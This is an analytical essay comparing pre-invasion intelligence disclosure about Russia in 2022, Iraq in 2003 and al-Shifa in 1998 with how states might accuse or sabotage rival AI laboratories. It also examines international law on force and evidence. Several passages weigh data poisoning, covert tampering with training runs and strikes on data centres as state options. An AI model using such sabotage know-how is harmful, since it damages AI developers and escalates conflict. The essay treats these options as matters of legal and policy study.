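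In 1992 the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project, argued that nuclear treaties should give citizens a duty to report their own government's violations and protect them when they did. He meant both people living near a weapons site and insiders who could see its purchases and hiring. Negotiators of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons considered such a clause but did not agree to it. In AI, an engineer inside the laboratory could report whether people still direct the research, which satellites and customs records can't show. But without documents to examine, others would have to take the report on trust, and an engineer in China would run a far greater risk in making it.

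## What did publishing intelligence before Russia's 2022 invasion achieve?

In the autumn of 2021 the American and British governments believed, largely on secret evidence, that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. They briefed allies privately and, from December, published some of what they knew. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. Outsiders could check some of the published claims at the time but had to take others on trust, so the episode helps show what each kind of disclosure can achieve.

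### From private briefings to the Security Council

*Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, recounts how the United States warned other governments before the invasion. In mid-October 2021 President Biden's advisers told him that Russia was planning to attack on several fronts, take Kyiv within days and install a friendly government. They based this assessment on intercepted communications, human sources and satellite images. At a summit in Rome at the end of the month, Biden shared some of this intelligence with the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy, but only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. In early November Secretary of State Antony Blinken briefed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. CIA director William Burns went to Moscow to warn Vladimir Putin that the United States was watching his troops.

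In mid-November Avril Haines, who oversaw the American intelligence agencies, briefed the ambassadors of all 30 NATO members. Britain, Canada and the Baltic states accepted her assessment. Other allies asked for more proof and received some, but the Americans held back much of the raw intelligence to protect their sources. France and Germany remained unconvinced. The allies eventually agreed to start planning in case the Americans were right, even if they still disagreed about Russia's intentions.

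The public campaign began on 3 December, when the *Washington Post* published a story that, according to Jones, the White House had deliberately leaked. Officials had given the newspaper an unclassified document with a map and satellite photographs. The map showed 70,000 Russian troops in four places, with a forecast of up to 175,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *US intelligence warns of Russia planning massive military offensive against Ukraine* (2021). DW's *US claims Russia planning Ukraine offensive* (2021) gave the current number as 94,000, which was Ukraine's estimate. *US intelligence sees Russian plan for possible Ukraine invasion* (2021) reported that American officials stressed the intelligence did not show Putin had decided to carry out the invasion plan.

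In January the disclosures turned to Russia's covert preparations. On 14 January the Pentagon said that Russia had positioned operatives to stage an attack on Russian speakers in eastern Ukraine and blame it on Ukraine. On 20 January the United States named four Ukrainians it accused of working for Russia, including two sitting members of parliament. At the end of the month it said that Russia was building field hospitals and stockpiling blood near the border. On 3 February the State Department alleged that Russia was planning a fake atrocity video. On 11 February Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told Americans to leave Ukraine because an invasion could begin any day.

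Blinken took the warnings to the UN Security Council on 17 February. He said that Russia had more than 150,000 troops near Ukraine and would attack "in the coming days" after manufacturing a pretext (Axios, *Blinken lays out Putin's playbook for Ukraine invasion at UN hearing*, 2022). He said the pretext might be a staged bombing in Russia or a staged drone strike on civilians, but admitted that he did not know which form it would take (Besheer, *Blinken at UN*, 2022). Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Vershinin, called the statement "regrettable" and "dangerous" and said that Russian forces were on Russian soil, according to Reuters. Putin recognised two separatist regions of eastern Ukraine as independent states on 21 February and invaded on 24 February.

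### What outsiders could check

The disclosures differed in how much they allowed outsiders to test.

| Disclosure | Grade | What outsiders could check before the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings to NATO governments, November | Secret intelligence | Nothing, though allied officials could question the briefers and consult their own agencies |
| Satellite photographs of Russian forces, 3 December | Released evidence | The troops and equipment, against commercial images |
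| Forecast of up to 175,000 troops, 3 December | Declassified claim | The size of the build-up, by waiting |
| Operatives ready to stage an attack, 14 January | Declassified claim | Almost nothing |
| Field hospitals and blood, 28 January | Declassified claim | Perhaps the hospitals, but not the blood |
| Planned atrocity video, 3 February | Declassified claim | Nothing unless the video appeared |
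| Attack "in the coming days", 17 February | Declassified claim | Only the troops already in place |
| Commercial images and residents' videos of convoys | Open-source evidence | Where the forces were, and often when they arrived |

In *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*, Dylan and Maguire (2022) similarly distinguish raw intelligence, such as an image or a recorded call, from finished reports and from statements that merely draw on intelligence. They find that most of what the British and US governments released before the invasion was in the last category and highly sanitised, except for satellite images and confidential briefings to trusted journalists. The campaign was remarkable far more for how often the two governments spoke than for how much evidence they showed.

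Governments have sometimes released more. Dylan and Maguire recall that in 1927 the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, quoted decrypted Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. His government had no other way to prove its charge of espionage. The Soviet Union then changed its codes, and Britain could no longer read them.

The forecast of 175,000 troops was the most useful of the declassified claims, because outsiders could watch it come true. The published figures rose from 70,000 in early December to more than 130,000 by 11 February and 150,000 a week later. Anyone who doubted them could look at commercial satellite images. Teirilä (2024), in *Deterrence by Exposure*, notes that the *Guardian* set British officials' assessments beside independent images and other open sources. He thinks this made the officials more believable after Iraq.

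But the visible troop buildup did not show whether Russia meant to invade. In December the force near the border still lacked the support units it would need to invade, according to CBS News' *U.S. warns of possible Russian invasion of Ukraine with 175,000 troops*, so it might have been a bluff. By February the preparations were harder to explain that way, and Dylan and Maguire ask why anyone would move field hospitals, bridging units and spare ammunition on such a scale without meaning to use them. Moving blood supplies would be even stronger evidence, since donated red cells keep for only about six weeks. But the only public evidence of this was the word of unnamed officials, and Ukraine's deputy defence minister denied the report.

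Putin hid his decision from nearly everyone, including most of the people who would carry it out. Jones writes that Russian field commanders had not received the war plans and that many troops did not realise they were probably heading into a war. This puzzled the American analysts listening to them. An honest source in one of those units might have reported that no invasion was coming.

The Americans' view of whether Putin had decided to invade also changed. Burns left Moscow in November believing that he had, but officials were still saying in December that the intelligence did not show this. Biden did not say he was "convinced" until the last week before the invasion, as RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* recounts. An accusation like this alleges capability, intention and imminence. Outsiders could confirm Russia's capability early, but they had to take the other two largely on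 trust until the attack began.

### The alleged video

At the State Department's briefing on 3 February, the spokesman, Ned Price, and Matt Lee of the Associated Press argued about what counts as evidence. Price said that Russia was considering a propaganda video blaming Ukraine, with false explosions, corpses and actors posing as mourners. He described the video as one of several pretexts Russia was developing and said it might not use this one. When Lee asked for the evidence, Price answered that the government had declassified the information. Lee asked where it was, and Price replied, "I just delivered it." The transcript, in the U.S. Department of State's *State Department Press Briefing* (2022), shows that they returned to this point repeatedly.

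Lee was right that he had received only an allegation, because Price offered no image, intercept or document that a specialist could examine. Price in effect asked for trust, saying that the government protects its sources and declassifies only information it is confident in.

Price then explained that the announcement was meant to deter Russia from making the video, so if none appeared, that would not mean Russia had never planned one. Lee answered, "But then it's unprovable." Price's reasoning was sound, but it meant that nothing Russia did or failed to do could have refuted the claim, although the appearance of such a video would have supported it.

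The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *The U.S. Warning of a Fake Russian Video Isn't Alex Jones Territory* defends the warning but concedes that Price handled the questions badly. It argues that the allegation fit Russia's past use of fabricated evidence, and that announcing the plan made any such video less believable. This is a good defence of the announcement as a warning. Thin evidence is reason enough for viewers to be careful about believing the next video, but it would have been a poor reason to punish Russia.

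The video Price described never appeared. Other apparent fabrications did, and outsiders exposed them with open-source methods. On 18 February the leaders of the two separatist regions released videos announcing an emergency evacuation, but data in the files showed that the videos were two days old. The investigative group Bellingcat later examined images of a supposed roadside bombing near Donetsk. A forensic pathologist told the group that one victim's skull appeared to have been cut open in an autopsy before the explosion. These findings made American claims about Russian methods more credible, but they didn't show that Russia had planned the video Price described.

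### Why Iraq made people doubt the warnings

Lee told Price that he remembered the claims about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Many European officials remembered them too. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell offered the Security Council more evidence than Blinken would 19 years later, and much of Powell's case was wrong.

Besides the intercepts, photographs and defector's story, Powell made three important claims. He said that Iraq had, by a conservative estimate, 100 to 500 tons of chemical-weapons agent, and that it had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes that most American experts believed were for enriching uranium. He also repeated a captured terrorist's account of Iraq training al-Qaeda members to use chemical and biological weapons. The prisoner later withdrew his account. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, found that Iraq had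 destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. It found no sign of the mobile biological-weapons laboratories that the defector had described, and concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

Outsiders corrected some of these claims before the war. Powell had admitted that experts disagreed about the tubes, and UN nuclear inspectors could examine them and question the Iraqis who had ordered them. On 7 March 2003 the inspectors' chief, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that they had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. Nobody could check the defector's story in this way. German intelligence had questioned him, and the Americans knew his story mainly through German reports. His claims were among the most frightening in the speech, and they went uncorrected the longest because they were the hardest to check.

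The failure gave foreign governments a good reason to discount declassified claims from Washington. It also showed them that exhibits can mislead, since Powell had presented many. Dylan and Maguire point out that George Tenet, the head of the CIA, sat behind Powell as he spoke. Tenet's presence showed the audience that the intelligence agencies endorsed the case, but it did not make the case stronger.

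Teirilä recounts that Sullivan answered the comparison with Iraq in February 2022 by saying that the government had used intelligence then to start a war, but was now trying to stop one. Blinken likewise told the Security Council that he had come "not to start a war, but to prevent one", as quoted by Grier (2022) in *Not to start a war but to prevent one*. People who want to prevent a war can exaggerate too, so this distinction doesn't show whether the intelligence was accurate. But it does affect how much proof an audience should demand, because the main harms from a false warning about Ukraine would have been embarrassment, anxiety and damage to Ukraine's economy, while the mistake about Iraq helped to cause a war.

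### Why France and Kyiv expected no invasion

French intelligence saw the build-up but judged an invasion unlikely. General Thierry Burkhard, head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that his services had thought an invasion would be too damaging for Russia and that Putin would choose another option. At NATO in November, French and German officials also argued that the Russian force was too small to occupy Ukraine. General Éric Vidaud, who ran French military intelligence, lost his post in March 2022, reportedly because of these failed predictions, though Teirilä adds that his superiors had earlier complaints.

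The French were largely right about how much Russia would lose by invading. Russia failed to take Kyiv and withdrew from northern Ukraine within six weeks. The Americans correctly predicted the attack but expected Kyiv to fall in days. Putin seems to have shared the Americans' low opinion of Ukraine's defences, and the French wrongly assumed that he saw the risks as they did. More satellite images would not have helped the French much, because they already accepted that Russian troops were near Ukraine.

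Some allies may have doubted the warnings partly because they had not seen the best evidence. Teirilä notes that the United States shared more intelligence with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, its closest intelligence partners, than with its other allies, and thinks this contributed to the early scepticism. But Germany and France still had doubts after several further rounds of briefing, so secrecy cannot be the whole reason.

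Ukraine's leaders had different reasons for doubting the warnings. Zelensky told Blinken in November that the information was not specific enough, and his advisers asked why the United States had not sent more powerful weapons if the danger was so urgent. Ukrainians had also lived with Russian threats for eight years. In January Burns gave Zelensky a much more precise warning, including that Russia intended to seize Hostomel airport near Kyiv. Russian airborne troops landed there on the first day of the war.

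Zelensky also had reasons to sound calmer than he was. He feared that talk of invasion would ruin the economy, and that mobilising the army would let Putin accuse Ukraine of provoking him. In August 2022 he told the *Washington Post* that an open warning would have cost the country $7 billion a month. In November 2021 his military intelligence chief, Kyrylo Budanov, had publicly predicted an attack. Outsiders who treated Zelensky's calm as evidence about Russia's plans gave it too much weight.

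Russia used the disagreement between Ukraine and the United States at a Security Council meeting on 31 January. Its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, rejected the American accusations and pointed out that Ukraine's own president and defence minister said they saw no threat, according to the United Nations summary. A government's public case that a rival is threatening a third country is weaker if that country disagrees, whatever its reasons.

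### Did disclosure deter Russia?

Teirilä and Jones both ask what the campaign achieved, but their evidence is limited. Teirilä compares press reports from December 2021 to the week of the invasion with what one would expect if the West was trying to deter Russia by exposing its plans. Jones builds a narrative from public Western sources, many of them later interviews with the American officials who ran the campaign and had an interest in its reputation. Neither had access to the Russian government's records, so both can say much more about what Washington intended than about what Putin thought.

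The campaign failed to deter Russia. Teirilä explains this by comparing it to crime prevention, where deterrence depends on both the chance of being caught and how severe the punishment is. Publishing the intelligence made it nearly certain that the world would know Russia was the aggressor, but it could not make the punishment severe, and Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine. According to Jones, Putin had built up financial reserves and expected Europe's need for Russian gas and political troubles in Berlin, Paris and London to limit sanctions.

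The timing was also poor. If Burns was right that Putin had already decided by early November, the first public release came a month too late to influence the decision. Teirilä adds that it is harder to deter an attack on a third country than on oneself, and harder still once a crisis has begun. Disclosure may have delayed the attack or changed its form, but nobody can tell without Russian records. Exposure did not stop a leader who had probably made his choice and expected a tolerable penalty, though one who was still undecided might respond differently.

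### Did it discredit Russia's pretexts?

The campaign probably did more good by preparing people to doubt Russia's justifications. Russia offered them anyway, and Putin claimed in his speech announcing the invasion that he was protecting people from genocide. But by then journalists and Western officials expected fabrications. When the separatists' evacuation videos appeared, people immediately checked when the speakers had recorded them. In 2014, Russia had seized Crimea with soldiers in unmarked uniforms while denying that they were Russian, and the denials had slowed the Western response. Several of Biden's advisers had served in government at the time and, Jones writes, were determined not to let it happen again.

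The disclosures' contribution to the later consensus is harder to measure. On 2 March 2022 the UN General Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw, by 141 votes to 5 with 35 abstentions. By then Russian columns were approaching Kyiv, and no staged incident in the east could have excused an invasion on that scale. Many governments would have rejected the pretexts without any warning from Washington. RUSI, a British defence research institute, calls the early exposure of Russian plans innovative but questions its effectiveness. It also mentions the risk that false alarms would make later warnings less credible. American intelligence had pointed to an attack around 16 or 17 February, and when none came on the 16th, Russian officials mocked the prediction.

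### Did it unite allies and speed up sanctions?

The allies united quickly once the invasion began, and the earlier warnings had given them time to prepare. But intelligence shared privately seems to have prompted most of that preparation. Jones attributes NATO's agreement to start planning to weeks of classified briefings and telephone calls, in which doubters could question the people who held the evidence. The agreement worked because it did not require anyone to admit being wrong. The public releases probably made it easier for leaders to explain the preparations to voters, but the invasion settled the argument with France and Germany.

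Private planning mattered most for sanctions too. From November an American team planned responses to different possible Russian attacks, covering the first two weeks of a war and including the loss of Russian gas. Biden told the Treasury to design sanctions that would hurt Russia while sparing allies as far as possible. Within days of the invasion, the United States, the European Union and Britain blocked a large part of the Russian central bank's reserves. The speed suggests that preparation helped, though governments seem to have chosen the central-bank measure only after the fighting began.

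Governments publicly threatened sanctions if Russia invaded, and they imposed the main ones only after it did, so they did not have to rely on public evidence of its plans alone. Nobody had to decide whether a secret report about Putin's intentions was good enough to justify freezing Russia's reserves, because by then his army was in Ukraine.

Jones doubts that public disclosure on this scale will become normal. He expects governments to keep using it in confrontations short of war, but stresses that each release reveals something to an adversary about whom the United States is spying on. Much of the campaign's success with allies came through classified channels, so a government that publishes nothing may lose less than the publicity of early 2022 suggests. It would have more trouble persuading audiences that receive no private briefings, such as its own voters and neutral countries.

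### What disclosed intelligence does to public opinion

Polls taken around Powell's speech give a rough idea of how far such evidence can move the public. Gallup found that 58% of Americans favoured invading Iraq just before the speech, 63% just after it and 59% by the middle of the month. Each poll interviewed about 1,000 people, so a difference of about four points between two polls could arise by chance. A presentation full of images and recordings, by one of the most trusted men in American politics, thus raised support by perhaps five points for about two weeks. The polls don't show how much of that rise was due to the evidence rather than to Powell's reputation or other news that week.

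Experiments can separate these things better because researchers randomly assign what each person sees. *Private Eyes in the Sky* (2021), by the political scientists Erik Lin-Greenberg and Theo Milonopoulos, uses survey experiments to examine how people respond when commercial satellite images support or contradict their government. They found that these images can move opinion in either direction. That fits what happened in 2022, when independent images of the build-up helped officials whose word many people doubted. But an image that persuades people a base exists may also lead them to accept a claim about the base's purpose that the image doesn't support.

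Europeans were not especially hard to convince that Russia would invade Ukraine. The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, polled seven countries in late January 2022 and found that about half of people in France and Germany expected an invasion that year. The French public was more inclined to expect war than French intelligence was. The poll doesn't show whether American disclosures, pictures of tanks or existing opinions of Putin had persuaded people.

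### The event that sabotage prevents

The American warnings are now widely known to have been right because the invasion happened. Teirilä points out in his Swedish summary that if publishing the intelligence had stopped the attack, the public would have thought the warnings false and alarmist, even though they had achieved their aim.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the accusation against Russia is true. The observer puts the chance of an invasion at 70% if the accusation is true and 2% if it is false. After an invasion, the observer should be about 97% sure that the accusation was true. If nobody tries to stop Russia and no invasion comes, that figure should fall to about 23%. But if someone makes a threat that is certain to prevent an invasion, there will be no invasion whether the accusation was true or false, so the observer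 learns nothing from its absence and should stay at 50%.

Sabotaging an AI project creates this problem because it is meant to prevent the event that would confirm the intelligence. If a government expects a laboratory to automate its research in March and ruins the laboratory's computers in February, the lack of automation in March will be equally consistent with the government's account and the laboratory's. Covert sabotage would leave even less evidence, because the laboratory's own engineers may attribute the damage to ordinary failure.

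The saboteur would not learn whether it was right either. The United States discovered its mistakes about Iraq because it occupied the country and could search it. A government that ruins a training run from a distance cannot do that, so it could act on the same bad source several times without noticing. It also could not build a public record of accurate predictions, which is how American intelligence recovered some of its reputation in 2022.

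Physical remains can sometimes confirm an accusation when no later event does. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that it believed was a nearly finished nuclear reactor. Syria denied this and cleared the site. The following April the American government published photographs taken inside the building before the attack, and UN inspectors who visited in June found uranium particles. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. Outsiders could partly check the accusation because a reactor has a distinctive structure and leaves traces in the soil. A data centre would offer neither kind of evidence of automated research. The best evidence would be the laboratory's code and records, which its owner could delete or refuse to show.

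A state accusing a rival's AI project would also use intelligence for a different purpose. In 2022 the United States published its claims mainly to warn people and to threaten penalties if Russia acted. A state that publishes intelligence to justify sabotaging a laboratory is asking others to accept harm to a rival before the predicted event, as Powell did in 2003. Its audience should ask for the standard of proof that would have been right for Iraq. A state could copy the 2022 approach by threatening penalties and imposing them only after the rival had openly crossed a line, but supporters of MAIM fear that by then the rival might be too far ahead to stop.

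The forecast of Russia's build-up suggests that an accuser could take the more modest step of predicting events that come before the dangerous one and letting others see whether they happen. American officials said in December that the Russian force would grow, and outsiders watched it grow, so the officials had some credibility before it was clear whether there would be a war. A government worried about an AI laboratory could likewise predict a large delivery of chips or a new power connection. Correct predictions would show that it had good information about the project, but not what the new computers were for.

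## Does public evidence make sabotage or an attack more lawful?

If a government published conclusive evidence that a rival laboratory was about to automate AI research, international law would probably still forbid the government from bombing the laboratory. A state may use force mainly in response to an armed attack, and research is not an attack, even when outsiders can verify it. Evidence matters once a state has a legal ground for acting, because it must then show that the facts support that ground.

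### The rules, and where MAIM's measures fall

The UN Charter forbids member states to threaten or use force against each other. The exceptions are consent, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence against an armed attack. Many governments and lawyers think a state may also defend itself against an attack that is imminent. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, expressed no view on this in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), because neither country had raised it.

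In the same judgment, the Court distinguished armed attacks, which it called the "most grave" uses of force, from lesser ones. In its view, a border skirmish may be unlawful without giving the victim a right of self-defence. The United States has long rejected that distinction.

A separate rule, non-intervention, covers pressure that falls short of force. It forbids a state from coercing another over matters the other may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. It does not forbid most sanctions. The International Court of Justice did not find that the United States had broken this rule by ending aid to Nicaragua, cutting its sugar quota by 90% and imposing a trade embargo.

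Countermeasures are normally unlawful acts that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in 2001. The other state must have committed a wrongful act, and the response must be proportionate and must not involve force. The injured state should normally demand compliance first. A state that misjudges the facts is responsible for its own breach.

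| Measure | Main rule | What the accuser would need |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | No general ban, though the method may violate the rival's sovereignty | Usually nothing |
| Covert tampering with data or a training run | Non-intervention, and perhaps sovereignty | Nothing if it breaks no rule; otherwise an earlier wrongful act by the rival |
| Cyberattack that wrecks cooling equipment or a power plant | Probably the ban on force | An actual or imminent armed attack, or Security Council authorisation |
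| Missile strike on a data centre | The ban on force | The same |
| Wider hostilities | The ban on force | The same |

It is unclear when tampering counts as a use of force. Hines, in *Reinterpreting the Legality of Forcible Self-Defence in Response to Non-Kinetic Cyber Attacks*, finds no consensus on how the UN Charter's rules apply to cyberattacks, especially those that cause no physical damage. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares the covert sabotage it describes to Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's nuclear programme. But Stuxnet destroyed centrifuges, so it is a better precedent for wrecking a cooling system than for corrupting training data.

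The legality of threats matters too, since MAIM is a theory of deterrence. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that a threat of force is unlawful if carrying it out would be. A government that openly threatens to bomb a data centre may therefore break the law before it attacks.

### Corn and Jensen's case for lawful sabotage

The book chapter *"Attacking" Big Data* (Corn and Jensen, 2023) examines whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to develop AI. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, summarised the chapter in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*.

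They conclude that China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to amount to a use of force or an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not respond in self-defence. In most cases it is not a prohibited intervention either, so the United States would have no wrongful act to justify countermeasures.

Corn and Jensen argue that some sabotage needs no such justification. They think data poisoning, or corrupting training data so that a model learns badly, would probably not count as force. They know of no rule against cyber sabotage as such, just as there is none against espionage. Such an operation could still be an unlawful intervention, depending on its intended outcome. It might be coercive if the United States meant to dictate China's actions or take away a choice that was China's to make. They say lawyers would have to judge each case separately, with very little state practice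 to guide them, and add that they are not advocating such operations.

Their argument is weaker if sovereignty is a separate rule that cyber operations can break. France has taken roughly that view, while Britain has denied that such a rule exists. In the Nicaragua case, the Court found that American reconnaissance flights had violated Nicaragua's sovereignty, although they were not attacks. A government that shares France's view would probably treat tampering inside its data centres as unlawful even if the damage was slight.

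MAIM also fits the argument badly, because it aims to make a rival abandon a line of research that the rival is free to pursue. Sabotage that follows a public ultimatum is harder to defend than quietly slowing a competitor, since the ultimatum is evidence of a coercive purpose. Being open about the policy has moral advantages, but it could weaken the legal case for carrying it out.

### Why proof of progress is not enough

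In the opening case, perfect evidence of automated research would prove that the rival was doing something lawful. A similar problem arose when the United States called Nicaragua's military build-up excessive and a sign of aggressive intent. The International Court of Justice held that no rule limits a state's armaments unless that state has accepted one, by treaty or otherwise. No treaty currently prohibits the United States or China from automating AI research.

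A treaty could change this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that provides for "Protective Actions" against states that try to build superintelligence, with narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort. If a country joined and then secretly broke the agreement, proof of its research would be proof of a wrongful act, which could justify countermeasures. The airstrikes would be harder to justify, because the UN Charter overrides conflicting treaties and a treaty does not bind countries that stay out. The draft is meant to deter even those who wrongly think superintelligence would be beneficial, but they would have the least reason to sign.

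Persuasive evidence could also provide a legal ground for force by convincing the Security Council to authorise it, which the Council can do against a threat to peace before anyone has attacked. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution. The Council might act against a project in a smaller country that none of the five protects, but not against the American and Chinese projects that MAIM is mainly about.

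The International Law Commission's articles also let a state plead necessity if breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The state that suffers the breach need not have done anything wrong, so necessity fits better than self-defence when the fear is that a laboratory will lose control of its AI. Evidence would be central, because the peril must be objectively established. Necessity is probably the best legal argument for sabotage that falls short of force, but courts have rarely accepted the plea, and most lawyers think it cannot excuse an armed attack.

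### Could a bid for superintelligence be an act of war?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". They say that if only a rival had superintelligence, it would be an imminent threat to other states' existence, which could make sabotage a proportionate response. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which they call preemption.

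"Act of war" is mostly a political term today, and the UN Charter's test is whether there is an armed attack. Hendrycks and Khoja use "imminent" for the moment when a rival gains the power to dominate, but the law of self-defence concerns the moment when it is about to attack. Even after a laboratory succeeded, its government would have to decide to build weapons with the technology and to use them.

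The classic statement of imminence comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Hendrycks and Khoja expect a state to have months or years to disrupt recursion, which weakens their case under this test because the state would also have time to deliberate.

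American and British officials have defended a broader test based on how grave and likely an attack is and whether a state is about to lose its last chance to prevent it. This helps Hendrycks and Khoja considerably, because if superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, its last chance to defend itself might come long before any attack. But the broader test still requires reason to believe that the rival will attack, and being unable to trust a rival's promises is not evidence that it plans to attack.

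Governments have reacted inconsistently to attacks on facilities that might one day produce weapons. In 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor and argued that waiting would have made a safe strike impossible. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor drew little protest, but Israel offered no legal justification at the time, so the limited protest is weak evidence that governments thought the strike was lawful.

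Some scholars want to loosen the rule. In *Embodied artificial intelligence and jus ad bellum necessity*, Francis Grimal and Michael Pollard propose letting states act against a "non-imminent and latent threat", a conclusion they call "undeniably controversial". They still require a threat of grave force, so a laboratory's progress would not be enough without evidence of how its government might use the results.

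The shift in norms that Hendrycks and Khoja expect could eventually change the law, because customary law changes when states adopt a new practice and come to believe it is lawful. But a rule that treated a bid for decisive power as an attack would have allowed the Soviet Union to bomb Los Alamos in 1944. Governments that hope to lead in AI have reason to resist such a rule.

### What a state must prove when it does have a ground

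In the Nicaragua case, the United States claimed to be defending El Salvador, whose rebels were allegedly receiving arms from Nicaragua. It withdrew from the proceedings in January 1985, partly because it would not show sensitive intelligence to a court that included judges from the Soviet bloc. The International Court of Justice found that some arms had passed through Nicaragua until early 1981, but did not find the Nicaraguan government responsible. Better intelligence about the shipments could not have made the American claim valid, because the court also held that supplying arms to rebels would not be an armed attack.

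The Court was sceptical of several kinds of evidence that governments use in public. It held that press reports could corroborate a fact but not prove it, and warned that many reports may come from a single source. It gave ministers' statements the most weight when they went against their own country's interests, and otherwise treated them "with great reserve". By this standard, a declassified claim about a rival's laboratory would prove little.

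A government can also harm itself by releasing evidence. In 1984 the United States gave the Court eight aerial photographs of ports, camps and other sites in Nicaragua. The judges used them as evidence that American aircraft had been violating Nicaraguan airspace. A state that published files taken from a laboratory's servers would likewise supply evidence of its own intrusion.

An accuser cannot use force to obtain better evidence either. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, Britain had swept Albanian waters for mines, partly to collect proof that Albania was responsible for damage to its warships. The Court refused to recognise a right to intervene for evidence, noting that such a right would belong mainly to powerful states. It did allow Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, because Albania controlled the territory. That would help an accuser who cannot inspect a rival's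 laboratory, but the Court also required that the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt.

In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice (2003) examined an American claim of self-defence in much more detail. In October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and the US Navy destroyed Iranian oil platforms three days later. In April 1988 the US warship *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine, and the navy attacked more platforms. The United States blamed Iran for both incidents. Iran was at war with Iraq at the time and suggested that Iraq might have been responsible.

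The Court placed the burden of proof on the United States, so it did not have to decide whether Iran or Iraq had more probably fired the missile. It found the American satellite images of the alleged launch area too unclear, even with experts to explain them. A Kuwaiti officer said he had seen the missile overhead, but he gave his statement ten years later, and only the English version of his statement mentioned the missile's direction. Shipping organisations and *Jane's Intelligence Review* had publicly blamed Iran, but the Court did not know what evidence they had relied on.

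The evidence about the mine was stronger. Mines found nearby had serial numbers matching others from Iran, including some aboard an Iranian vessel. The Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". A court would probably respond similarly to an accusation against an AI laboratory based on chip purchases and power use, since a reasonable inference from them may still leave another explanation open.

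The United States also had to show that destroying the platforms was necessary. It asked for some discretion because it had acted in good faith, but the Court held that the test of necessity is "strict and objective". The Court noted that the United States had complained to Iran repeatedly about mines but apparently never about military activity on the platforms. The United States had also attacked one platform as a "target of opportunity". The Court rejected the claim of self-defence. It also rejected Iran's claim for compensation, but on other grounds.

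Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake can excuse a state that defends itself against an attack that was never coming. The International Court of Justice's "strict and objective" test suggests that it cannot, which would leave a government legally responsible for sabotage based on a false positive. The judges did not say exactly how certain they needed to be, and Judge Rosalyn Higgins criticised this omission in a separate opinion.

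### Is there a duty to publish the evidence?

No general rule of international law requires a state to publish its evidence before it acts. Article 51 of the UN Charter requires members to immediately report measures taken in self-defence to the Security Council, but a state can meet this requirement with a short letter and no supporting evidence.

Failing to report an action to the Security Council can still weaken a state's claim of self-defence. The United States never reported its actions against Nicaragua as self-defence, and the International Court of Justice thought this was hard to reconcile with the later US claim that they were. A government that secretly sabotages a data centre in what it regards as self-defence has the same problem, because it cannot report the act without admitting it.

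The International Court of Justice's judgments bind only the countries in each case, but governments and lawyers treat its reasoning as strong evidence of the law. The United States, China and Russia do not accept its general jurisdiction, so a dispute over an AI laboratory might never reach it. The International Law Commission's articles are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them.

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed that accusations against states of wrongful cyber activity "should be substantiated". The UN General Assembly endorsed the group's report, but it is not binding, and "substantiated" need not mean proved in public. British and American legal officials have since said that international law does not require a state to disclose its evidence when it blames another for a cyberattack. The statement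 also fits MAIM awkwardly because it concerns accusations of wrongdoing. It would apply more directly to a government that blamed a rival for ruining its training run than to one that accused the rival of automating research.

### The soil sample from al-Shifa

On 20 August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, and killed a night watchman. Al-Qaeda had bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania 13 days earlier, killing more than 200 people. The United States reported the strike to the Security Council as self-defence. Because the embassy attacks had already happened, the dispute was largely about whether the factory had anything to do with them. A state accusing an AI laboratory usually could not point to an attack that had already happened.

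American officials said the factory was involved in making chemical weapons and had links to Osama bin Laden. Their main physical evidence was soil that a CIA agent had secretly collected near the site. They said a laboratory had found EMPTA in it, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. Officials described the result but did not release the sample for independent testing.

Some of their other statements soon proved wrong. Officials had suggested that the factory made no commercial medicines, but it was one of Sudan's main producers, and a UN committee had approved a shipment of its veterinary medicine to Iraq. Officials learned only after the strike that a businessman named Salah Idris had bought the factory five months earlier. The United States froze his bank accounts, then released the money in 1999 when he challenged the freeze in court.

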